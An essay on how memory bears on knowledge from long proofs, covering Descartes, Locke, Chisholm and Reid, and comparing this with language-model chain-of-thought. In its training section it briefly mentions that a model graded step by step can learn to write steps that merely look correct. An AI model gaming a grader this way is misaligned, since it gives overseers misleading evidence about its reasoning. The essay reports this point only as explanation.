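# Memory in Long Human Proofs and in the Chain-of-Thought of Language Models

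## Long proofs and the written reasoning of language models

A mathematical proof is a deductive argument, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Some proofs run to hundreds of pages. By the end of a long proof, a person no longer has most of the earlier steps in mind, so she relies on memory for what she has already shown. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about how she can still know the conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also write out long sequences of steps before they answer, which raises the question of whether any of this debate applies to them.

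### A seven-line example

A demonstration is a proof in which each step from the starting points to the conclusion is certain. The classic proof that the square root of 2 is irrational (that no fraction of whole numbers equals it) is short enough to give in full.

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q².
3. So p is even, because odd numbers have odd squares.
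4. So p = 2k for some whole number k.
5. Then q² = 2k².
6. So q is even, by the same lemma.
7. But then p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts line 1.

In this proof by contradiction, the prover assumes the opposite of what she wants to show and derives something impossible from it. Squaring both sides of line 1 and multiplying by q² gives line 2. Putting 2k in place of p in line 2 gives 4k² = 2q², and halving both sides gives line 5. A lemma is a small result proved on the way to a larger one, and the lemma here is that odd numbers have odd squares. Its one-line proof is that any odd number has the form 2m + 1, and its square, 4m² + 4m + 1, is also odd. Since p² is twice a whole number, it is even, so p cannot be odd.

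Line 4 only restates line 3 in symbols. Other steps depend on lines further back. Line 7 depends on the words "no common factor" in line 1, which no line in between has used. A prover who has forgotten those words by line 7 has no contradiction, because a fraction can have an even numerator and an even denominator, as 6/4 does. Line 6 depends on the lemma from line 3, which the prover doesn't prove again.

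A practised reader can perhaps keep nearly all of a seven-line proof in view at once, but this quickly becomes impossible as proofs get longer. Each step takes time and attention, so while the prover is checking that 4k² = 2q² gives q² = 2k², she is not also going over why odd squares are odd. In a proof of several hundred steps, she may use a lemma she proved last week. Paper helps only partly. If she looks back at line 3, she sees that she wrote "p is even", but to see again *why* p is even she has to redo the step, and meanwhile she loses sight of something else. Descartes compared a long deduction to a chain whose links nobody can take in at one glance, and wrote that deduction "in a sense gets its certainty from memory".

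### Justified belief, and a priori justification

Justification is whatever makes it reasonable to hold a belief. Someone who guesses that √2 is irrational has a true belief without justification, and would gain justification by following the seven-line proof. A justified belief can still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives the example of believing that two quarts of any liquid added to two more quarts make four. This belief can be reasonable, but it is false because the molecules of some liquids pack together when they mix. Most philosophers think that knowledge requires both justification and truth, but most also think that justified true belief is not quite enough, because of counterexamples named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier.

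A belief is justified a priori if its justification needs no support from sense experience. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, gives the truths of mathematics as the standard example and contrasts them with the truths of the natural sciences. Anyone who understands the words can see that all crows are birds, but learning that all crows are black requires observing crows.

A priori justification can also go wrong. It seems justified a priori that a heap of beans is still a heap after losing one bean, and that a cone of ten thousand beans is a heap. But removing the beans one at a time then leads to the conclusion that zero beans make a heap, so at least one of the two claims must be false. Saying that a prover has a priori justification for her theorem therefore does not rule out that she made an error.

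Whether a long proof gives a priori justification depends on what "experience" means. If it covers only the five senses, my neighbour's belief that he had cereal for breakfast is a priori, because it rests on his memory and not on anything he now sees or tastes. Hardly anyone wants to say that, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a wider reading, on which a priori justification must also be independent of memory, introspection and testimony. On that reading, the prover who reaches line 7 by relying on her memory of line 1 no longer seems to have a priori justification, although mathematics was supposed to be the standard case of it.

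The encyclopedia's own proposal is that a belief has a priori justification when the justification rests solely on understanding the proposition. This fits the crow example better than it fits theorems, because many people understand what it means for √2 to be irrational but could not say whether it is until they have seen a proof.

One response is that there is more than one kind of reliance on memory. In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge holds that knowledge from a long deduction is still a priori because memory can be purely preservative, meaning that it keeps an earlier step available for later use without adding a premise about the past.

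### How a language model would write the same proof

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. In one example, the model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens roughly match words, but words in other languages break into more tokens. The German title of Einstein's paper on E = mc², for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

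Suppose a user asks a model to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. The software splits the request into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and runs these lists through the many layers of a neural network. One such run is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, often the most probable and sometimes a slightly less probable one, and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs another forward pass on the longer text, so the word "Suppose" in line 1 and the token after it come from separate passes. The whole seven-line proof takes about two hundred passes, and the loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

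The context is all the tokens the model can draw on at a given forward pass. It contains the user's request and everything the model has written so far, and both affect the next prediction. When the model starts line 7, the words "no common factor" are still in the context exactly as written. Modern contexts hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, so a proof has to be very long before its opening lines no longer fit.

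The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network computes, stay the same throughout a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that only the context and the network's internal activity change, and that whatever the model picked up during the conversation is lost when it ends.

To avoid processing the entire text from scratch for every new token, the software stores some internal results for each earlier token. These results are lists of numbers called keys and values, stored in the key-value cache, and later forward passes read them through a mechanism called attention. The chapter *Transformers*, from a 2025 draft of the same textbook, presents the cache simply as a way to save computing time by not recalculating these numbers. By line 7, then, the model still has the text of line 1 and the stored results from processing it.

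A language model can answer a problem without writing out any steps, and early models mostly did. Researchers then found that models did better on hard problems when the prompt included worked examples or told the model to go step by step. The intermediate text a model writes before its answer is called its chain-of-thought. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers now train models to write one by default.

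The training method uses problems whose answers a program can check. In one of the textbook's examples, the model must work out how many cups of seed a man needs to feed birds half a cup every morning and half a cup every afternoon from December to February. The model writes out some reasoning and gives a number. If the number is 90, it receives a reward, meaning that an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like this one more probable. Repeating this over many problems is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

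The best-known public example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its forerunner, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. During training, the model's responses grew longer, its results improved, and it began to return to what it had already written, often after a "wait" or an "alternatively". DeepSeek did not reward individual steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons for this choice. One is that when a second model grades the steps, the first can learn to write steps that merely look correct.

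This matters especially for proofs, because their value is in the steps. A request to prove that √2 is irrational already states the conclusion, so a program that checks only final answers has nothing to grade.

This training rewards correct answers, and longer chains-of-thought came with them, so the common claim that it rewards long chains-of-thought is only loosely true. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* reports that rewarding length itself produced much longer responses but no real gain in accuracy.

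The models in that experiment were small, but Marjanović and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, where each problem has a best range of reasoning lengths and accuracy falls beyond it.

The chains are nevertheless long. The 228,000 that Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with in *MEMENTO*, on mathematics, science and programming, averaged about 10,900 tokens. They describe an ordinary chain-of-thought as a flat stream in which the model has no way to mark an intermediate result as worth keeping. In the √2 proof, the obvious things to mark would be the words "no common factor" and the lemma about odd squares, but in the context they have the same status as every "so" and "then".

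Readers can easily take such a chain, with its second thoughts and returns to earlier steps, for a record of somebody thinking. This impression is partly a result of how the developers trained the model. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the developers addressed this by first training the next version on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. The human tone of the text is therefore weak evidence about how the model arrives at its answers.

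### The question and the four points

A person who works through a long proof can rely on earlier steps and still know the conclusion. A language model that writes a long chain-of-thought is relevantly like that person only if it shares whatever makes this possible. Philosophers disagree about what that is, so the answer may depend on whose account is right. Their accounts also concern human minds, so anyone who draws a conclusion about chain-of-thought from Descartes or Burge is applying their views to a new case, which neither of them did.

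Human provers and language models can be compared on four points, starting with what each retains from earlier steps. A person may remember a lemma in different words from those she first used, or remember only that she proved it. The model has the exact wording in its context and the stored results in its cache. Its record is more exact, but a perfect copy of the sentence "p is even" does not by itself justify believing that p is even.

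Later steps in a written proof may not really depend on earlier ones. The proof that √2 is irrational is in countless textbooks and has very probably appeared many times in a model's training data. The model might write line 7 because proofs of this kind usually end that way, without using line 1. A student who has learned the proof by heart can do the same. In both cases, changing an earlier line and seeing what happens to the later ones would help show whether they depend on it.

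Even a careful prover has a small chance of making a mistake at each step, and a long proof has many steps. One mistake can undermine everything that depends on it. But people go back and check, and models trained as described above at least write text that looks like checking, so it isn't obvious that a longer argument must be less trustworthy.

A final question is whether the reasoning needs a single reasoner who persists throughout. The woman who writes line 7 of a proof is the same person who wrote line 1, which is plausibly part of why she is entitled to rely on her earlier work. A language model produces its first and last tokens in different forward passes, connected by the same weights, a shared context and the cache. It is unclear whether these connections can likewise entitle the model to rely on its earlier steps.

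## Descartes on keeping a whole demonstration in view

René Descartes (1596–1650) thought that people are most certain of what they see to be true all at once. A long proof is less certain because the prover has to remember parts of it. In his early work on method, Descartes gave advice on how to rely less on memory. In his later *Meditations*, he asked how anyone can be certain of a conclusion when they are no longer thinking about its proof.

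### Intuition, deduction and enumeration

Descartes worked on *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (1954 translation) in the 1620s, planned thirty-six rules and stopped at the twenty-first. In it he allows only two ways of reaching knowledge, intuition and deduction. By intuition he means a conception, formed by a clear and attentive mind, that leaves no room for doubt. His examples include that he exists, that he thinks, and that a triangle has just three sides.

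Inferences need intuition too. To infer that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1, a person has to see that 2 + 2 is 4, that 3 + 1 is 4, and that the equality follows. In Rule XI Descartes adds that she must grasp the whole of what she intuits at one time, not one part after another.

In Rule III, Descartes introduces deduction, which means drawing a necessary conclusion from things already known for certain. A single evident step still counts as intuition. He compares a longer deduction to a chain, and Burge takes up this comparison in his own account of memory. A person can know that the last link connects to the first if she has gone along the chain and remembers that each link joined the next.

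Descartes holds that long deductions give certain knowledge but get their certainty from memory, which he calls weak and perishable in Rule XI. In Rule XII he describes memory as bodily, a part of the brain that keeps shapes for a while, as wax keeps the mark of a seal. In his view, only the understanding perceives truth, and memory can at most help it.

Descartes sometimes wrote as if memory were almost the only source of error in reasoning, a view that is hard to believe and that he did not hold consistently. Gaukroger, in *Cartesian Logic*, cites his claim in Rule II that mistakes in reasoning never come from faulty inference, and quotes a later remark that even inattentive people can deduce correctly if they remember what went before. But in Rule VII Descartes complains about people who hurry and skip steps, and in Rule XII his example of a bad inference is someone concluding that a region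 is empty because she can't perceive anything in it.

His third term, enumeration, covers several ways of going through items systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020) distinguishes five, including surveying a problem before solving it and generalising from particular cases. Going back over the steps of a deduction to check them matters most for memory. Descartes warns that leaving out a single link destroys the certainty of the conclusion.

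### Running through the steps

In Rule VII, Descartes imagines someone who has worked out how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. She does not yet see how A relates to E, and can't work it out unless she remembers all four relations. If each magnitude is double the one before, for example, she must combine all four doublings to find that E is sixteen times A.

Descartes advises going through the relations again and again, taking in each one while already moving on to the next. Eventually the reasoner passes from the first to the last so quickly that she hardly relies on memory and seems to see the whole at once. Descartes repeats the advice in Rule XI, where he says that this practice makes knowledge more certain and increases how much the mind can take in.

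Descartes uses the word "seems" in both places, and it matters because a very fast succession is still a succession, which Rule XI doesn't allow in an intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a single intuition can include only a limited number of relations. Someone who keeps extending the series will eventually lose track of some of them, however often she goes over it, so the remedy is an ideal that people can't always reach.

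Descartes says the exercise also helps people notice how the steps depend on each other. His example is a series in which each term is the same multiple of the one before, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Finding the two missing terms between 1 and 8 is hard because they must be found together. Finding the three between 1 and 16 is easier, though there are more of them, because the problem splits into easy parts. The middle term is 4, because 4 × 4 = 1 × 16. The same method then gives 2 between 1 and 4, and 8 between 4 and 16.

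If the remedy worked perfectly, the prover would grasp the premises and the conclusion in one intuition, and no steps would be left. Gaukroger discusses Ian Hacking's view that deduction therefore has no real role in knowledge for Descartes. Hacking compares Descartes to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called proofs "gas" that stimulates the imagination of pupils. Hacking also cites Descartes's doctrine that God creates mathematical truths by willing them, and so does not need to prove them. Gaukroger objects that Descartes developed this doctrine separately, never connected it with intuition, and thought that nobody could compare human knowledge with God's. Hacking's reading also fits the limiting case much better than it fits actual provers, who have to go through the steps before they can compress them.

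### Writing the rest down

In Rule XVI, Descartes recommends writing down whatever does not need attention at the moment, using the shortest possible symbols. He says that memory is often unreliable and that, with the help of writing, "we shall leave absolutely nothing to memory".

Scaramal (2025), in *Descartes on the Role of Diagrams and Symbols in Mathematics*, explains how much Descartes cared about notation. One of Descartes's examples in Rule XVI is 2a³, which replaces a long description in words and leaves out everything superfluous. He also introduced the raised numerals that mathematicians still use for powers, such as the "p²" in the proof that √2 is irrational.

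Thomas Hobbes objected that symbols make a proof shorter to write but no quicker to understand, because the reader has to turn them back into words and then attend to the ideas as well. Scaramal answers that this is true only of readers who are not yet fluent in the notation, because fluent readers don't translate "p²" into anything.

But Descartes did not think that a written record could replace intuition. In Rule XVI, he goes on to tell the reader to run through the written symbols as in Rule XI, and to intuit as many as possible at once. He also distrusted signs that people use without thinking of their meaning. In a passage from his *Principles of Philosophy* that Scaramal quotes, he observes that people remember words more easily than things, and often assent to words they do not understand because they think they once understood them. A prover can do the same when she reads "p is even"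 in her own handwriting and continues without thinking about what it means.

### From seven lines to a thousand

The proof that √2 is irrational is a good test of the remedy. The first time through, the prover works out each line slowly. After a few passes, she can grasp lines 2 to 6 as a single thought: if p² = 2q², then p is even, and so is q. Until line 7, she can leave on paper the assumption that p and q have no common factor.

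Paper works perfectly for this assumption because she never proved it, but less well for the lemma about odd squares, because she could forget the lemma's proof.

She can compress the proof further by reorganising it. Every positive whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number; for example, 12 is 2² × 3. Squaring doubles the exponent, and the odd part stays odd because of the lemma. So p² contains the factor 2 an even number of times, while 2q² contains it an odd number of times, and the two can't be equal. A practised reader can nearly take this in at a glance. This version still needs the lemma, but it no longer needs the condition "no common factor", so she can't go wrong by forgetting it.

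However, someone who goes through an argument quickly may miss a false step. Suppose a student adapts the seven-line proof to √4. From p² = 4q² she concludes that p is divisible by 4, so p = 4k. This gives q² = 4k², so she concludes that q is also divisible by 4, which contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor. She has "proved" that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. She wrongly assumed that p must be divisible by 4 whenever p² is, but 36 is divisible by 4 and 6 is not.

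If she goes over this argument twenty times, it will feel smoother but be just as wrong. Descartes could correctly reply that she never clearly saw the bad step, because there was nothing to see. But she would still need a way to distinguish seeing a step from being used to it, and she can't do that by how quickly she passes over it.

A proof of a thousand lines is too long for Descartes's remedy in its simple form. At one line per second, a single pass takes almost 17 minutes, and people can keep only a few separate items in mind at once. Practice helps, since an expert sees in one step what a beginner has to derive in five, but it would have to reduce the number of steps far more than that.

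Provers can divide the proof, much as Descartes divided the problem of the missing terms. Suppose that every ten lines prove a small lemma, every ten small lemmas prove a larger one, and the ten larger lemmas together prove the theorem. This gives 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 groups of ten, each perhaps small enough to take in at once. When the prover looks at the last group, she sees at once that the theorem follows from the ten larger lemmas, but she is no longer looking at the other 110 groups, so she relies on memory for the fact that she proved those lemmas.

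Dividing a proof reduces what a reader has to remember from a thousand lines to a few results, but she still has to remember those. Either nobody is certain of theorems with long proofs, or something makes it reasonable to rely on results whose proofs are out of view.

### Remembered conclusions in the Fifth Meditation

Descartes addresses this problem in *Meditations on First Philosophy*, first published in 1641 (Jonathan Bennett's 2004 version). He tries to rebuild his knowledge after rejecting everything he has any reason to doubt, including simple arithmetic, since he might go wrong even when he adds two and three.

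In the Fifth Meditation, Descartes observes that he can't help believing what he clearly perceives, but also that he can't keep his attention fixed on one thing. For example, while he follows the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, he can't doubt it. Later, when he remembers only the conclusion and that he once perceived it very clearly, he can. He reasons that he may be naturally liable to go wrong even in what seems most evident, since he has been sure of things before that he later judged to be false.

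Descartes's solution is that God exists and does not deceive. He infers that whatever he clearly perceives is true, so it is enough to remember that he perceived the proof clearly. He applies this to everything he remembers having proved in geometry. He explains his past mistakes by saying that he had never clearly perceived those things. He could say the same to the student about her √4 proof, though it would not have helped her at the time.

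This doubt can affect short proofs as well as long ones, but someone with a short proof can choose whether to look away from it. In a long proof, she has to look away from the first lemma to reach the theorem, so she is in the situation the Fifth Meditation describes before she has finished.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* explains how Descartes distinguishes *cognitio*, which includes being clearly aware of something, from *scientia*, knowledge that no later doubt can shake. An atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But Descartes denies that the atheist has *scientia*, because he can't rule out that he is deceived about what seems most evident to him. Even if this doubt never occurs to him, someone else might raise it. A belief can be justified in the ordinary sense and still be much less secure than *scientia*.

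### What God is supposed to guarantee

The theologian Antoine Arnauld suspected that Descartes was reasoning in a circle, using his clear perceptions to establish that God exists and God's existence to establish that his clear perceptions are true. Descartes answered by distinguishing what people clearly perceive now from what they remember having clearly perceived. He held that people can't doubt God's existence while they attend to the proof of it. Afterwards, knowing that God exists lets them rely on what they remember having clearly perceived.

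Mattey (2011), in *Lecture Notes on Meditation Five*, reconstructs this answer step by step. The thinker clearly perceives now that God exists, and he is sure of what he clearly perceives now, so he is now sure that God exists. From this he concludes that whatever he clearly perceives at any time is true. The remaining step, which Mattey calls the trickiest, is to fix this conclusion in his mind so that he still can't doubt it when he is no longer attending to the proof.

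Willis Doney proposed in the 1950s that Descartes's God guarantees memory. On this reading, if someone remembers having clearly perceived a step, God ensures that she did. The circle then disappears, because the proof that God exists relies on present perceptions, not memory. D'Amato (2012), in *What is the Cartesian Circle?*, quotes the sentence that best supports this reading, in which Descartes tells Arnauld that it is enough to remember something clearly.

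Harry Frankfurt attacked the memory reading in the early 1960s. *Descartes' Recurring Problem With Circles* (Parmar, 1999) quotes Frankfurt's main objection, which is that memory cannot be both fallible and vindicated by God or anyone else. People do misremember things, and Descartes knew it. In a conversation with Frans Burman in 1648, he said that he had nothing to say about memory and that anyone who doubted their own should use written notes, which would be odd advice if God guaranteed memory.

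The triangle example also counts against Doney. Descartes supposes that he *correctly* remembers having perceived the proof clearly, and says he can still doubt the theorem. He worries that something he clearly perceived might be false. This suggests that God guarantees the truth of past clear perceptions, and that people are themselves responsible for remembering accurately. The sentence to Arnauld is compatible with this, so the truth reading fits the texts better.

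It also brings back Arnauld's circle, since the proof that God exists depends on clear perceptions. Mattey's reconstruction shows how someone could become unable to doubt that clear perceptions are true, but a person can be unable to doubt something without having a good reason to believe it. D'Amato describes two ways out. Frankfurt later argued that Descartes wanted to show only that reason is consistent, not that its results match reality. Bernard Williams thought that Descartes was defending the rule that one should accept whatever one has clearly perceived at any time. Williams considered this structure sound, but thought that the proofs of God's existence were invalid. *In Defence of Descartes* (Nelson, 1964) discusses Frankfurt's article and argues that there was no circle.

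The two readings have different consequences for a long proof. Suppose a prover at line 900 uses a lemma she remembers proving at line 40. If God guarantees memory, she can be sure that she clearly saw why the lemma was true, and her theorem is as secure as if she had the whole proof in view. This can't be right, since provers do misremember their lemmas. If God guarantees only the truth of what she clearly saw, she has to make sure that she did see it and that she remembers the right lemma. She has to do this for all 110 groups that are out of view, so she still needs the notes and repeated checks that Descartes recommends in the *Rules*.

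Both readings also have trouble with the proof that God exists. Doney, in *Descartes's Conception of Perfect Knowledge*, starts from the passage where Descartes compares the certainty of this proof with that of the triangle theorem. The proof of God's existence also has several steps, and someone still working through them can't yet appeal to God to guarantee her memory. Either she can hold the whole proof in view, or she relies on memory without that guarantee. But if she may rely on unguaranteed memory here, it is unclear why she may not do so in geometry.

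Someone who rejects all of Descartes's proofs of God's existence can still accept his standard for certainty. It requires the reasoner to see for herself that each step follows, not just to have a correct record of the steps. When she reaches the conclusion, she must either see all the steps together or have good reason to think both that she saw clearly why each step now out of view followed and that what she sees clearly is true.

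## Locke on remembering that something was proved

John Locke (1632–1704) thought that someone who has forgotten a proof can still know the theorem, because she remembers having proved it. Descartes had needed God to justify the step from "I once saw this clearly" to "this is true". Locke relied on a more modest principle, that relations between numbers or shapes never change.

### Actual and habitual knowledge

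In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defines knowledge as perceiving that ideas agree or disagree. To know that white is not black, for example, is to perceive that these two ideas disagree. Often the relation isn't obvious, and we need other ideas to connect the two. Nobody can see directly that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, so a geometer looks for other angles that are equal to both.

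Locke believes that people can think clearly about only one thing at a time. If this definition limited knowledge to what a person is perceiving at the moment, "he that knew most, would know but one truth".

Locke distinguishes actual from habitual knowledge. Actual knowledge is the mind's present view of how some ideas are related. Someone has habitual knowledge if she once clearly perceived the relation and stored the proposition in her memory, so that she agrees without hesitation whenever she thinks of it again. A mathematician who once understood a proof that √2 is irrational still knows this habitually while she is cooking dinner.

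Habitual knowledge comes in two degrees. With simple truths, such as that three is more than two, a person sees the relation again each time the proposition comes to mind. With theorems, she may remember only that she was convinced. A year after following a proof that √2 is irrational, most people probably remember only that it convinced them.

Locke admits that he used to place a man's conviction that something was proved, when he has forgotten the proof, "between opinion and knowledge". It seemed better than taking another person's word, but such a man may appear "rather to believe his memory than really to know". On reflection, Locke decided that this conviction is true knowledge and perfectly certain.

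Locke doesn't say what made him reconsider. A university lecturer suggests a motive in *Locke, Essay IV.i; ii.1-7,14; iii.1-14,17-18,21*. If people knew a result only while they had its proof in mind, long demonstrations would be impossible, because the prover would stop knowing each lemma when she turned to the next and would have to prove it again whenever she needed it. This is a good reason to want Locke's new view to be true, but it doesn't show how someone who has forgotten the proof can know the theorem.

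### The substitute proof

Locke's explanation is that a different proof has replaced the forgotten one. His example is a man who once followed the demonstration that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles, but can't now recall it. The man still perceives that the two ideas agree, but other ideas now connect them. He remembers that he was once certain of the theorem, and he relies on what Locke calls "the immutability of the same relations between the same immutable things". If the angles once equaled two right angles, they always will.

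This reasoning relies on Locke's view that the idea of a triangle doesn't change. It wouldn't work for most things people remember. Someone who remembers that her front door was locked this morning can't conclude that it is locked now, because someone may have unlocked it since.

Written out in full, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. I once clearly perceived a proof that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles.
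2. Whatever anyone clearly perceives a proof of is true at that time.
3. This theorem states a relation between unchanging things.
4. Relations between unchanging things never change.
5. So the theorem is true now.

Only premise 1 is about the thinker's past, and it would be false if he had gone for a walk that afternoon instead of doing geometry. The others are general claims or claims about triangles, and their truth doesn't depend on whether he ever studied geometry.

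Locke spends most of his effort on premise 4, although few people worry that a theorem has stopped being true since they proved it. They are more likely to doubt premise 1 and worry that they never proved the theorem properly.

Locke also uses premise 4 to explain how a demonstration about one triangle can give knowledge of all the others. Without it, he says, the geometer would have to repeat the demonstration for each new diagram. This seems to be a mistake, because the fact that a relation never changes over time doesn't show that it holds in other triangles. The proof is general because it uses nothing peculiar to the triangle on the page, such as the length of its sides.

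Premise 1 is also ambiguous. Locke moves between saying that the man remembers having perceived the demonstration and saying that he remembers having been certain, but the student who "proved" that √4 is irrational was certain too. If premise 1 means only that the thinker felt certain, his memory may well support it, but the theorem doesn't follow. If it means that he clearly perceived a proof, the theorem does follow, but remembering how sure he felt isn't enough to establish the premise. Locke probably meant "certain" in the stronger sense, in which being certain of something is a way of knowing it, but the man still has to tell, years later, whether he is remembering that kind of certainty or only a feeling of it.

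Locke writes that the man "remembers, i.e. he knows", because remembering is only reviving past knowledge. In that sense, nobody can remember a proof that never took place, but people can seem to remember one, and they may be unable to tell the difference. The lecturer points out that the substitute proof works only if the thinker can be sure he isn't misremembering, and that Locke assumes the thinker can.

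### Newton reads his own book

Locke's best example is Isaac Newton. When Newton reads a proposition in his own book, Locke writes, nobody can deny that he knows it to be true, even if he doesn't have in view the chain of ideas by which he discovered it. Most readers can hardly follow that chain, so Locke thinks keeping all of it in memory may be beyond any human being. Newton knows the proposition because he remembers that he once saw how the ideas were connected.

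The example is persuasive partly because it sounds absurd to deny that Newton knows his own results. It also separates remembering that something was proved from having a written record of the proof. Suppose Newton and a visitor read the same sentence in the same copy of his book. The visitor has to take Newton's word for it, while Newton remembers having worked it out. If Newton had forgotten that too, he would have to trust the book much as the visitor does, even though he wrote it. Locke would then have to say that Newton no longer knows the proposition in the way described, however accurate the book is.

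Locke adds that Newton knows the proposition as certainly as he would know that one man had wounded another, if he remembered seeing it happen. This is a surprising comparison for a mathematical truth, because a witness's memory is good evidence but comes from experience, and the witness may not have seen clearly. If Newton knows his theorems in the same way, part of his evidence for them concerns a past event, his having proved them.

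### What a long deduction loses

Locke is less confident in the following chapter. In Jonathan Bennett's 2004 version of the *Essay*, Locke compares knowledge from a long proof to a face reflected from one mirror to another, growing a little dimmer each time. He holds that every step of a demonstration must be intuitively certain, because otherwise it would need its own proof. The prover must also keep all the steps in mind and be sure that she has left none out. Memory is not always good enough for this in long deductions, so demonstrative knowledge is less perfect than intuition, and people often accept falsehoods that they think they have demonstrated.

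The lecturer finds this explanation of error puzzling. A person who forgets a step should get stuck, not reach a false conclusion. For example, someone who forgets in the √2 proof that p and q have no common factor gets stuck. To reach a false conclusion, he argues, she would have to misremember, for example by thinking she had taken a step she never took. But elsewhere Locke treats clear memories as beyond doubt.

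Forgetting a condition can lead a prover to a false conclusion. Suppose she has shown that if xa = xb and x is not zero, then a = b. A hundred lines later she remembers this as "if xa = xb, then a = b". Since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2, she can now conclude that 1 = 2. Locke was right that losing part of a proof can lead to this kind of error, though he gives no such example.

Locke offers another explanation of error later in the *Essay*, in a passage the lecturer quotes. Impatient people glance at a proof, or skip it, and settle for whatever seems most likely. Someone who only glanced at a proof may accurately remember reading it and agreeing with it. But premise 1 of the substitute proof is still false, because she never clearly perceived why the theorem was true.

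Both kinds of error make it hard to accept that remembered conviction "comes not short of perfect certainty". Locke says at the end of the same section that memory is not always as clear as perception and decays with time. He could reply that only clear memories give certainty. But the prover would then need to know which of her memories are clear enough, and the person who dropped "x is not zero" may remember her shortened lemma very clearly.

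### Chisholm on a priori proof

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999) accepted that people can know a theorem with the help of memory, but denied that such knowledge is a priori. The unsigned paper *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* quotes the passage from the 1977 edition of his *Theory of Knowledge*. Chisholm starts from Descartes's remark that we may know the conclusion of a long deduction if we remember having deduced it step by step. He objects that someone who relies on memory at various stages is using premises about what she happens to remember, and that these premises are contingent, meaning they could have been false. She may have "demonstrative knowledge" in a broad sense, but she has no a priori demonstration.

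Chisholm considers the same substitute proof as Locke but reaches a different verdict. A single contingent premise about the thinker's past makes the whole argument depend on experience, even though the theorem itself could not have been false. This verdict fits his wider theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he proposed principles for how memory, like perception, helps to justify beliefs about the external world.

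The unsigned paper sets out assumptions under which Chisholm would be right. On these assumptions, a belief that is not self-evident is justified only if the believer can call to mind an argument for it, and a further argument for each premise that is not self-evident, until only self-evident premises remain. Nobody can recall all of these arguments after a long proof. The prover still has the axioms and the theorem, but "if the axioms are true, so is the theorem" is not self-evident, since she needed a hundred steps to show it. She can argue that she seems to remember deducing the theorem and would not seem to remember this unless she had deduced it, but neither premise is self-evident a priori.

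On Chisholm's account, someone who can reproduce a short proof has a priori justification for the theorem, but loses it when she forgets how the proof went. An expert may have a priori justification for a theorem that a beginner can know only from experience, although both have followed the same proof. Chisholm could accept this, since he is describing how a person knows a theorem and not what kind of theorem it is. But it would mean that much of mathematicians' knowledge of their own subject is partly empirical.

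### A regress of memory premises

A stronger version of the view would require a premise about memory every time a prover uses an earlier line. Suppose that at line 900 she wants to use a lemma from line 40. She adds the premise "I remember proving this lemma" and begins to infer that the lemma is true. The inference takes time, so the new premise becomes an earlier line before she finishes. To use it, she needs the premise "I remember that I remembered proving this lemma", and using that premise requires another, so she never reaches line 901.

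Neither Locke nor Chisholm has to accept this stronger version. Locke's substitute proof is short enough for the prover to hold all four premises in mind at once, and Chisholm's point concerns proofs that are too long for this. But the regress does show that some earlier thoughts must support later ones without any premise about memory, at least for a second or two. Burge distinguishes using memory from using premises about it, and he thinks earlier thoughts can support later ones in this way throughout a long proof. On his view, as Lawlor (2002) summarises it in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, memory therefore adds no new demand for justification.

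A related and harder difficulty is that the prover's argument assumes she usually did prove what she seems to remember proving. If she needs an argument for this too, she might point out that her memory has served her well, but she knows about those past successes mainly by remembering them. A proof that memory is reliable would hardly help, because if it were long, she would no longer have its beginning in mind when she finished, and would have to rely on her memory of having proved it.

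*Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* describes Chisholm's victory as pyrrhic. If people must be able to argue for everything that is not self-evident, including the reliability of memory, then nobody has any justification, a priori or empirical, for believing a complicated theorem. It seems more reasonable to give up that requirement than to conclude that mathematicians have no good reason to believe their theorems.

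The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) gave up the demand for a further argument to support what we remember. In *Memory*, he considers his belief that he washed his hands and face that morning. Unlike an axiom, this belief does not strike him as necessary, and if anyone asks why he holds it, he can only say that he remembers the event distinctly. On this view, someone who distinctly remembers proving the lemma at line 40 needs no further argument to believe that they proved it.

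But if the prover may trust her memory that she proved the lemma, it isn't obvious why she may not trust her memory of the lemma itself. A defender of Locke can answer that proving the lemma was an event in her life, which she can remember. Remembering the lemma may be no more than still believing it, and people believe many things for which they never had a good reason. If she remembers proving the lemma, she at least knows where her belief came from.

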